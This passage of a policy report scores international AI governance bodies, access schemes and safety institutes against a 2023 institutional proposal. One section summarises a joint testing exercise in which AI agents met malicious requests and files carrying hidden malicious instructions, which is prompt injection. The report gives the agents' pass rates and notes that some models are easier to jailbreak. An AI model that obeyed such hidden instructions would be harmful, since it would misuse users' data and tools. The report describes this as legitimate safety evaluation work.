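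WAICO's missing powers alone don't show that it is an empty institution in Dimitrov's sense, because that depends on motive. Governments may leave out inspections because they want to block them, or because they wanted an organization for training and trade in AI.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a platform for discussion, so it is weak by design. Its first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, had more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In their summary, the co-chairs call for more computing power, data and skills in developing countries, and for the protection of human rights and children. The second session is due in New York in May 2027.

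The Dialogue has assembled more governments than any other candidate, but it gets 0 on all four lines because it only discusses the tasks. It resembles the UN Forum on Forests in that respect. But Dimitrov's decoys create a false impression of progress, while the General Assembly's resolution describes the Dialogue accurately. The Dialogue would become a decoy if governments began citing it as a reason not to negotiate standards elsewhere.

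### The G7 Hiroshima framework

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process comes closest to the standards Ho and colleagues had in mind. The process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organizations developing advanced AI systems in October 2023, three months after their paper. The code covers risk assessment before and after release, security, and reporting on what a model can and cannot do. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework in which developers describe how they apply the code, and about 20 organizations published reports that spring.

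As a standard setter, the Hiroshima process scores 1 for function, because the code is specifically about advanced AI, and 1 for operation. It scores 0.5 on each of the other three criteria because China is not in the G7, the leaders' endorsement is political, and the work depends on OECD staff. The mean is 0.7.

The same framework looks much weaker at monitoring. It is arguably less demanding than even the Paris Agreement, the mildest precedent Ho and colleagues cited, because that agreement obliges states to report, while companies choose whether to answer the OECD's questions. The author gives the framework 0.5 for the monitoring function but 0 for mandate, because the OECD cannot require a report or check one.

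The monitoring scores reflect a weakened mandate, with a mean of 0.5 but a minimum of 0. The mean alone could mislead a reader into thinking that the G7 had built half of an inspection system.

### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened for signature a binding treaty on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026. They were the EU and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan.

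Only the EU had ratified the Framework Convention. The Council of Europe announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, two months before the WAICO ceremony, although Magliveras writes that nobody has ratified the convention. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by member states of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so the convention needs at least four more ratifications, including three from member states.

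This treaty is probably best described as stalled, a diagnosis that neither Dimitrov nor Gray provides. It is hard to call it too new after more than two years, and it has not decayed, because it has never operated.

The convention also requires its parties to address the risks from private companies, which build most frontier models, but lets them choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's main principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". A party could therefore ratify the convention and place few new duties on the developers that Ho and colleagues were worried about. The convention also has exclusions for national defence, national security, and research and development.

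Parties would have to report periodically to a conference of the parties, a modest form of monitoring. On both standards and monitoring, the author gives the convention 0.5 for function, membership and mandate, and 0 for resources and operation because the conference does not yet exist. The resulting mean is 0.3, the same as WAICO's for standards. The two treaties have very different sponsors, but governments have been much readier to sign both than to ratify them.

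### The EU's enforcement powers

The European Union has the strongest powers of any candidate. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

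These powers apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. Without the agreement of the United States or China, the EU has therefore obtained some of what an international inspectorate would provide. Its leverage resembles the import restrictions that Ho and colleagues suggested for AI from uncertified countries, except that the EU acts on individual companies.

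The Commission enforces only European law, not a standard that other regions helped to write. It can keep a model out of Europe, but the developer can still train and sell it elsewhere. By the cut-off date, the Commission had held these powers for only four months and had not completed a case under them.

On monitoring, the author gives the EU 1 each for mandate and resources and 0.5 each for function, membership and operation, for a mean of 0.7. The function and membership marks concern different gaps, so both are kept, although one could object that they penalize the EU twice for being regional. A regional body could monitor compliance with an international standard, and a global body could monitor compliance with a regional law.

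The EU also scores well on implementation support. The Commission published a code of practice and guidelines in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, and it assists the national authorities of 27 member states. The EU therefore scores 1 each for mandate, resources and operation. It scores 0.5 for function because it mainly helps its own members and companies that sell there, whereas the 2023 model was meant to help states in general. It also scores 0.5 for membership, which brings the mean to 0.8.

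### Private standards bodies

The joint work of ISO and IEC, which was already in the 2023 baseline, scores surprisingly well. Their AI committee dates from 2017, includes national standards bodies from the United States and China, and had published guidance on managing AI risks by July 2023. The author gives it 1 for everything except function, where it gets 0.5 because its standards are for AI in general. Its mean score is 0.9, both in 2023 and now.

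The G7 code does not affect this result, because the rule takes the body with the highest mean and the Hiroshima process reaches only 0.7. The code is still a real change, since no international text of this kind for developers of advanced AI existed in 2023. The improvement shows up only in the function mark, where the best available score has risen from 0.5 to 1. A weakness of using the mean is that an older institution with a budget and a full membership list can outscore a newer one that is closer to the proposal.

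This table brings together the marks for the multi-country candidates. It leaves out the Global Dialogue, which scores 0 throughout.

| Body and function | Function | Membership | Mandate | Resources | Operation | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC: standards | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| EU: standards | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Hiroshima: standards | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
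| Council of Europe: standards | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| WAICO: standards | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| EU: implementation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| WAICO: implementation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| EU: monitoring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Hiroshima: monitoring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Council of Europe: monitoring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

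### Whether the lack of inspectors is a failure

Apart from the EU, none of these bodies can examine a model without the developer's consent. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the 2023 proposal being scored.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" (Ho et al., 2023) makes monitoring optional, so WAICO can match the proposal without it. WAICO falls short mainly because it does not focus on advanced AI and its work on standards is vague.

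Other proposals from 2023 were much more ambitious. *Governance of superintelligence*, published by OpenAI's leaders in May, suggested an international authority for the most capable AI systems, something like the IAEA, with the power to inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how developers deploy and secure their models. WAICO has none of these powers, so its mandate would score 0 against this benchmark even if all the signatories ratified and the United States joined.

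WAICO might develop into an inspecting body over time, as the IAEA did. The IAEA opened in 1957, but the comprehensive safeguards that now cover most states came only after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. However, the IAEA's founding statute already authorized safeguards, including inspectors. None of WAICO's six functions does this, so its members would have to agree on the principle of inspection as well as the details.

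The two benchmarks therefore give different results on the same evidence, and people who call WAICO toothless are usually applying the stricter one. WAICO does lack the powers that the stricter benchmark requires, but this is not a departure from the 2023 taxonomy, which never required them.

### The dispute over WAICO

The best argument for WAICO is that it lets more countries take part. At the Shanghai conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) ("Global AI governance depends on action"), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Economic Daily*, says that governance is fragmented and that developing countries are seriously under-represented. This is a fair description of most of the alternatives. The G7 has seven members, and the evaluation network has ten. SESEC cites a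 Chinese estimate that WAICO's first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population.

WAICO could also make AI safer in places that a G7 code is unlikely to reach if it encouraged more rigorous testing of leading Chinese models. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová notes that studies have found some of these models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. They are spreading quickly because they are cheap and have permissive licences.

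The critics' case does not depend on WAICO having strong legal powers. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, argues in the same collection that institutions shape practice by convening governments, training officials and setting technical standards. Caster expects WAICO to normalize China's approach to AI, including "cyber sovereignty", a principle Caster thinks frees governments from international human rights law online. Members could then promote that approach in more influential forums. For now, though, Caster considers China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful".

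Blablová thinks it may be wrong to start by treating WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body, and that norms might spread through infrastructure and models instead of documents. Caster, on the other side, worries about much the same thing. If they are right, the mandate mark will miss most of WAICO's influence, good or bad, because it measures what the founding agreement allows the organization to do about rules.

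They disagree about whether members will have a real choice. SESEC, too, leaves open whether WAICO will be pluralist or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards in practice. WAICO's first appointments, working groups and training materials should provide better evidence than speeches. So far, joining WAICO has not meant leaving other groups. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe convention, and Kenya, another WAICO signatory, belongs to the evaluation network. These are only two examples, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea of two closed blocs.

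### Scores for the four functions

Input control has the least evidence of adoption. The author scores the export controls in the 2023 baseline 0 because no international body runs them. More recent American measures are also national. Blablová mentions export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, which the government required only briefly, and reviews of frontier models before release.

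The EU is a borderline case even here. Developers must notify the Commission when they use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, and a generous scorer could count this as monitoring an input. That would raise the function mark from 0 to 0.5 and the mean from 0 to about 0.6, because the EU would then also get credit for its staff, membership and legal authority. The author keeps the score at 0 because the threshold determines which rules apply to a model and gives the Commission no control over chips or data.

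The ranges on the other lines mostly reflect doubts about how to score the EU. A strict scorer could treat it as a single jurisdiction and exclude it, as national regulators are excluded. The best remaining scores would then be 0.3 for implementation support (WAICO) and 0.5 for monitoring (Hiroshima), both with a minimum of 0. A generous scorer could give the EU full marks for function, which would add 0.1 to both lines. The lower figure for standards comes from marking down the ISO/IEC mandate for having no specific duty to address advanced AI.

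| Function | Best body now | Mean | Range | Minimum | Mean in July 2023 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set safety norms and standards | ISO/IEC | 0.9 | 0.8–0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Support implementation | EU | 0.8 | 0.3–0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Monitor compliance (optional) | EU | 0.7 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Control inputs (optional) | None | 0 | 0–0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

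## Access to advanced AI: scoring the Frontier AI Collaborative

The Frontier AI Collaborative has two functions, developing frontier AI and distributing access to it. Development is far more expensive, and Ho and colleagues can be read as requiring only distribution.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" gave the Frontier AI Collaborative two purposes. The first was to spread the benefits of AI to societies that companies serve badly. The second, more speculative purpose was to give states a legitimate route to powerful AI, partly as a reward for accepting rules such as stricter regulation or limits on military AI. These purposes can conflict, because a program that spreads benefits should reach as many people as possible, but access only works as a reward if someone can withhold it.

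Almost every candidate pursues only the first purpose. Pax Silica is a US-led club of states built around technology, with 24 signatories, but *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes its focus as securing supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Exchanging access for safety rules would probably require US support. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

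### What counts as access to frontier AI

The 2023 definition of the access function covers both access to "cutting-edge systems" and the education, infrastructure and local business needed to use them. In this report, the first part counts as met if people in an underserved country can do real work, at a price they can afford, with one of the strongest models on sale anywhere at the time. This threshold rises as models improve, so a model that met it in 2023 would fail it now.

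A body needs both halves for a full function mark. The table shows what each kind of help would earn alone.

| What people receive | Part of the 2023 function | Meets the threshold? | Function mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training courses | Education | No | 0.5 |
| Internet connection | Infrastructure, but for everything online | No | 0 |
| Computing time | Infrastructure | Only if a strong enough model comes with it | 0.5 |
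| Open-weight models | Access to systems | Only if the model is strong enough and people can run it | 0.5 |
| Contracted access to the strongest models | Access to systems | Yes, if people can afford it | 0.5 |

Providing internet connections scores 0 because, if general connectivity counted, every rural phone company would earn partial credit as a Frontier AI Collaborative. The score stays at 0 even though people need to be online to use a chatbot on a distant server.

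Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have advantages over contracted access: users can modify them and keep their data on their own systems, and the developer cannot easily take back a copy. But users have to find their own chips and engineers.

Contracted access already exists on a small scale, mostly in rich countries. Anthropic is giving Australian research institutions AUD$3 million in credits for its models, according to Digital Watch's *IBM and ETH Zurich announce partnership on AI and quantum algorithms*. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in partner commitments to the Genesis Mission, a national program for AI in science. The commitments include computing credits and access to foundation models. The Genesis Mission is a national substitute for the Collaborative, and the Australian credits are one company's decision.

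### Current AI

Current AI, a nonprofit that launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is the closest match to the partnership that Ho and colleagues described. Its *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) announced $400 million from the French government, foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce. It listed nine partner countries: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. Current AI's three areas of work were data, openness and accountability, and did not include supplying frontier models.

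Commitments to Current AI had passed $400 million by July 2026, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, so the total may have barely grown in 17 months. Current AI hopes to mobilize $2.5 billion over five years. It made its first grants in June 2026, giving $3.2 million to four organizations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages and offline tools that keep Indigenous data in the territory it came from.

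Current AI has also helped build two products. Alpha Chat is an open-source chatbot that ten organizations built in seven weeks, each contributing a part such as a model or computing power. Suno Sutra, a joint effort with the Indian government's language unit, is a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Both could help people whom commercial developers neglect, but neither is likely to match the strongest models on sale.

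### UN finance and the capacity-building network

The UN has proposed a much larger fund but has not created it. In *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the UN Secretary-General proposed a Global Fund for AI, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, to help the least prepared countries reach a "minimum irreducible" capacity in computing, data, skills and the reuse of existing models. The report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". The fund would mainly move a group of countries from the lowest tier to the second over two to four years. Countries in the second tier are still running early pilots, so even a fully financed fund would leave them well short of frontier access.

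The report borrows ideas from the same health organizations that Ho and colleagues cited. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria releases money as recipients meet targets. Gavi receives money from vaccine bonds, which investors buy up front and donor countries back with legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. One suggestion for AI is that large technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. To raise $3 billion at the higher rate, they would need $6 trillion in transactions.

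Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026)). The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported that he would "soon" present recommendations for the fund. No donor appears to have paid into such a fund by the cut-off date. It was a difficult year to raise money. Guterres had warned in January that the UN itself was at risk of "imminent financial collapse" (Franczak and Abrar's *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (2026)), and development aid was shrinking.

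The New Delhi summit produced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework that does not require anyone to supply anything. A panel there discussed plans for a network of AI training and research centres. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) traces these plans to a UN advisory body's recommendation and an initiative by Saudi Arabia and Kenya.

That network now exists. Representatives of 19 countries and organizations signed its cooperation framework in Geneva on 5 July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). HIIG (2026), a Berlin research institute and the first German member, says the network consists mainly of universities, research centres and civil society organizations from more than 20 countries. China nominated a centre, but the regions HIIG lists do not include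 North America. The UN supports the network, but its members are individual centres, so the United States is not a participant simply because it belongs to the UN.

### European computing and WAICO

Shared public computing in Europe is better established than any of these schemes. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a partnership of the EU and more than 30 countries, buys supercomputers and gives researchers time on them. In 2024 the EU expanded EuroHPC's role to include "AI factories", which offer start-ups and small companies computing time and technical help. EuroHPC therefore provides infrastructure and support for local business, but mainly to Europeans.

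The UN's financing report finds the same problem more widely, with much of the available money having a national or subregional focus. African leaders resolved in 2025 to set up a $60 billion AI fund. The report says that even if the fund reached all 54 African countries, recently announced funding might still leave out 48 vulnerable states elsewhere.

WAICO's founding agreement includes a platform to match supply and demand for AI among members, but the agreement is not yet in force. China has also pledged 5,000 training places, or about 135 per country if all of them went to the other 37 signatories. China could honour this pledge without WAICO, so it does not raise WAICO's score.

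These are the author's scores for distributing access:

| Body | Function | Membership | Mandate | Resources | Operation | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| EuroHPC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| UN-supported network | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unknown | 0.5 | 0.4–0.6 | 0–0.5 |
| WAICO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

EuroHPC gets 0 for mandate because the 2023 model required a mandate to serve underserved societies, and EuroHPC's is to strengthen Europe. Current AI gets 1 for resources because the French government's €100 million alone could pay for many years of grants at the current rate. The table omits the proposed Global Fund and the New Delhi charter because neither is an organization.

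### Counting pledges and counting services

Current AI's score depends on whether the scorer counts its promises or what it has delivered. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, wants to offer a free "public option" for AI, with an open version of everything from chips to apps. A scorer who counted that aim as work done, and the launch of Alpha Chat as delivering it, would give Current AI full marks for function and operation.

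| Criterion | Counting pledges | Counting delivered services |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 1 | 0.5 |
| Membership | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mandate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Resources | 1 | 1 |
| Operation | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Mean** | **0.8** | **0.6** |

The gap would be wider if the resources mark depended on spending, because the first grants come to less than 1% of the commitments. That figure leaves out staff and whatever Current AI spent on its own products. Bdeir objects to this kind of comparison, telling an interviewer that "scale is not always the measure". That objection is fair for a project to preserve one Amazonian language, but less convincing for an organization that wants to give everyone an alternative to commercial AI.

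Some pledges deserve credit before anyone spends the money. The vaccine bonds worked because investors were willing to lend against donors' legal obligations. Current AI's $400 million in commitments is less firm than those obligations, but much firmer than its $2.5 billion target or the $3 billion Guterres requested.

Official progress reports can blur these differences. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks promises on AI capacity building, correctly marks its financing milestone as "Completed" because governments had asked only for a list of options and the Secretary-General submitted his report. But no financing scheme exists, so a scorer who counted completed milestones would wrongly credit the UN with one.

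### Whether markets made the Collaborative unnecessary

Perhaps nobody built the Collaborative because it wasn't needed. Companies give away capable models and sell access to better ones, often cheaply. The Next Web considers it an open question whether a nonprofit can compete with companies that give models away to win market share.

Ho and colleagues had three reasons to expect companies to leave gaps, and the objection is stronger against some than others:

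- **Depth of access.** Developers might restrict what outsiders can do with a model. Open weights have largely solved this, except for the strongest models.
- **Price.** Companies might charge too much for broad use. Free models help a lot, though someone still has to pay for the chips.
- **Fit.** Models might work badly in local languages or reflect the wrong values. Companies now build multilingual models, but Bdeir says they do it "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context". For some Indigenous languages, she notes, missionaries' Bible translations became training data before the communities had agreed to anything.

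Commercial access to advanced models does not count as adoption here, because the definition requires a body with the proposed features. Counting it would also add little to the gain, since companies were already selling access in July 2023 and the baseline would have to include them.

Another way is to call the function obsolete. If the need for it had disappeared, it should be removed from the list, not given a score of 1. The case for deeper access to models below the frontier can reasonably be called obsolete. The second purpose may be obsolete too, since a government will not accept inspections in return for a model it can already download. Only access to a stronger model could still serve as a reward.

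For the strongest models, the best answer is neither. Markets supply access, but without agreed terms on price, continuity or the grounds on which a country can lose it. Foreign customers had no say when the US government briefly required export licences for Anthropic's models. Cameron Kerry, a co-author of the Brookings briefing on the summer's summits, called this measure an embargo. Tanner and colleagues summarise Guterres as asking for "locked-in access for developing countries" at the UN's Global Dialogue in July, which suggests he did not think the market had provided it.

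A Collaborative that bought from American developers would have faced the same licence requirement, so it would need an agreement with the US government as well as contracts with companies. Private supply is not evidence against the Collaborative model, because drug companies were already selling vaccines when Gavi began negotiating bulk contracts with them, and Ho and colleagues expected the Collaborative to buy from AI companies similarly. The author therefore gives no marks for market provision.

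### Scores for the two functions

No international body develops frontier AI. Alpha Chat combines existing components, and Current AI's budget is far too small to train a leading model. Ho and colleagues noted that staying at the cutting edge already required significant funding in 2023. A generous scorer could treat Alpha Chat as a first step and give Current AI 0.5 on every criterion except mandate, which would make the mean 0.4.

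Current AI and EuroHPC have the same mean mark for access, and Current AI is listed because its lowest mark is higher. A strict scorer could exclude EuroHPC because it mostly serves Europeans, and lower Current AI's resources mark to 0.5 until donors have paid what they committed. The access score would then fall to 0.5. A generous scorer could accept Alpha Chat and the first grants as Current AI's main service, which would raise the score to 0.7.

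The baseline for access is 0, which matches the blank cell in the 2023 table. EuroHPC was already running supercomputers in July 2023, but they served science in general. If they counted as AI infrastructure, the baseline would be 0.6 and the gain would be 0.

| Function | Best body now | Mean | Range | Minimum | Mean in July 2023 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop frontier AI (optional) | None | 0 | 0–0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
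| Distribute and enable access | Current AI | 0.6 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |

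## Safety research: scoring the AI Safety Project and its national substitutes

Governments have not founded an international laboratory to research AI safety or to develop frontier AI. But two national institutes now do much of the work Ho and colleagues proposed for the AI Safety Project, so the project's score depends on how much credit national bodies get.

### The 2023 design and the evaluation network

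Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to lead the project, because perceptions of AI risk vary around the world. The project would need broader membership "in the long run" so that developers everywhere recognized its results. To attract members, it could publish its safety findings but let member states own or cheaply license its other inventions, an approach the paper took from CERN.

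The evaluation network is the international body closest to the proposed AI Safety Project. Its leadership fits the 2023 expectation, since the United States was its first chair and Britain became its coordinator in December 2025, but its resources fit much less well.

| Required in 2023 | What the evaluation network has |
|---|---|
| Leading researchers working together | Staff of the members' own institutes, who divide joint tests between them |
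| Substantial computing power | None of its own; individual institutes run the tests |
| Engineering staff | None of its own |
| Access to advanced models by agreement with developers | No announced agreements; individual members have them |
| Broad membership in the long run | The same ten members as in 2024, without China |

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes calls the network "a forum" and creates no fund or secretariat. It qualifies each of the four areas of work with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so members did not commit to any particular project.

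NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* (2024) announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as AI-generated images used for fraud. This was the sum of separate pledges by three governments and three private funders, and the network itself received no common budget. The largest pledge, $3.8 million from the US development agency, was for safe and responsible AI in partner countries more generally. The total includes only the first year of a four-year South Korean program worth $7.2 million.

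*Safer together*, a late 2024 article by The Future Society, recommended a secretariat to coordinate research and secure funding for the whole network. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* considered joint funding mechanisms and whether to include China. Britain's role as coordinator goes some way towards a secretariat, but the UK government mentioned no budget or staff when it announced the role. The shortage of people may be as serious as the shortage of money. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* pointed out that many international AI initiatives already compete for the time of a small community of expert officials.

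### What a joint exercise found

The network has run three joint testing exercises. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third and largest, which tested AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Every member except the United States took part. The report names 70 contributors (the author's count), a good size for a research team, but all of them had jobs elsewhere.

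Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its institute gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that the agents could do no real harm. Some tasks were malicious requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file containing hidden malicious instructions, or requests so vague that the agent might send private information to the wrong person. Human annotators and two other AI models then judged each agent's reasoning and actions.

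The larger agent, a closed model, passed about 46% of the tests on average across languages, and the smaller, open-weight one passed about 23%. These figures measure more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, on the vague tasks, could not operate the tools. The AI judges disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually because the judges were too lenient. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once, so small differences between languages mean little.

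The results in Farsi show what an international group can add. The Canadian team found that agents were less likely to obey hidden malicious instructions in Farsi than in English, but they also failed more often to operate tools. The team suspected that the agents were simply worse at following instructions in Farsi, and it expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. A team that tested only in English would have had no reason to notice this.

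Britain led the other half, on cybersecurity, in which British, Australian and EU institutes tested two openly released models. Many of its lessons concern the tests themselves. One task's instructions gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Faults in the test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, so an evaluator who looked only at final scores could have underestimated both models.

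The exercise shows that the members pool few resources. Singapore ran the fraud and leakage tests on its own software and sent the results to the other institutes to annotate. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* says members split the cybersecurity analysis in a similar way. Neither account describes any special access to models. The first exercise, in 2024, tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download.

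In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, comparing results, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping useful logs. According to the AI Security Institute, the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each published a further paper on a question the network had left open. This is useful safety research, but it covers only evaluation. The 2023 definition also includes training methods that reduce risky behaviour and ways to deploy models safely.

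### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has most of what the network lacks. It reports £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1 billion of public computing. Its funding seems to have grown quickly. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* put the British total at £100 million until 2030, about 18 months of funding at the current rate.

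Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026, and that the institute tests the most powerful models before their release. The institute also funds outside research. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects.

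The institute has recruited the kind of people Ho and colleagues hoped to attract. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. These three hires show that a public institute can compete for such people, but they are little evidence of the drain from developers that Ho and colleagues feared.

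The American institute, CAISI, is strongest on access to models. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* dates its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so evaluators can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agreements allow testing in classified settings.

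CAISI's funding is less secure than its access to models. The Centre for Future Generations contrasted Britain's long-term funding with uncertainty in the United States, and NIST's announcement of the new agreements gives no budget. CAISI's place in the US government is also uncertain. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, a consultative role. It is unclear whether the scheme will contribute to CAISI's evaluations or compete with them.

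The Alignment Project is harder to classify because Britain's institute leads it, but other governments, companies and philanthropists contribute to its grants and computing power for research on keeping AI systems under human control. It launched in July 2025 with £15 million and partners including Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, called international coordination necessary, according to Greenberg, a reporter for the news site DIGIT.

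That view is notable coming from a senior member of a national institute, and the project is more international than the institute itself. But a British government body still runs the project, so the author counts it as part of that institute's work. If it were scored as a separate international body, it would probably get 0.5 for everything except operation, and no more than 0.6 overall.

### The dispute over national substitutes

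The case for counting national bodies is that safety research is a public good, so people who did not pay for it can still benefit. For example, the evaluation network's 2026 guidance builds on a NIST document, so the other members gained from American work even though the United States had stayed out of the latest joint exercise. *Safer together* argues that institutes compete less for scarce talent if each concentrates on what it does best and shares the results. An international laboratory that repeated the same experiments would add cost but little benefit.

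But Ho and colleagues used the same idea to argue for an international project. A public good "may be underfunded by default", because each country can wait for another to pay. Britain's spending shows that one government may pay anyway, but the world's total spending could still be far too low.

The argument also applies only to what the institutes publish. A new method for testing agents is a public good once it is online. But if CAISI runs a classified test on an unreleased model, it may share the result with American agencies and the developer, while the governments of Kenya and Brazil learn nothing from it.

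Opponents of counting national bodies say the proposal's purpose was shared control. NIST says that CAISI's agreements help the US government understand "the state of international AI competition". A Chinese developer is unlikely to give an unreleased model, with its safeguards removed, to an institute with that task, and an American developer would be just as reluctant to give one to a Chinese institute. The network could test agents in Mandarin without a Chinese member, but it is much less clear that Chinese developers would accept its findings.

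The disagreement is therefore partly about what the research is for. The nationality of the laboratory hardly matters if the aim is to discover how to make models safer. But if rival states are to rely on the same test results before making an agreement, they need to help produce those results or at least be able to check them.

### A substitution test

The author's substitution test asks three questions about any body that might stand in for an international one.

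| Question | Evaluation network | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the work survive one government's withdrawal? | Probably | No | No | Doubtful |
| Can non-members use and check the results? | They can use the methods but not check every result | Only for published work | Only for published work | Only for published work |
| Who sets the agenda? | The members together | The British government | The US government | The British institute, with its partners |

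There is some evidence of how the network would cope if a member withdrew. American experts helped lead its first joint exercise, but the United States does not appear among the participants in the second, which are listed in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), or in the third. The work continued under Singapore, Japan and Britain, even though the United States had launched the network. The United States is still a member, so this was not a full withdrawal, and losing the coordinator would do more damage. Neither national institute could survive in the same way if its own government stopped funding it.

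In 2024, *Safer together* warned that relying too heavily on partner institutes in critical areas could be damaging, since political shifts or diplomatic tensions might end the cooperation. A small country that closed its own testing team because Britain had a better one would take that risk.

The network does fairly well on openness. Most of its test tasks came from public benchmarks, and Seah and colleagues explain how they adapted them. But they call the models "Model A" to "Model F", so an outsider can repeat the method but cannot confirm that a particular product passed 46% of the tests. This was reasonable, since they were studying test methods and did not want to rank products. The AI Security Institute lists transparency and reproducibility among the principles members agree on, but notes that they have not settled what evaluators should withhold.

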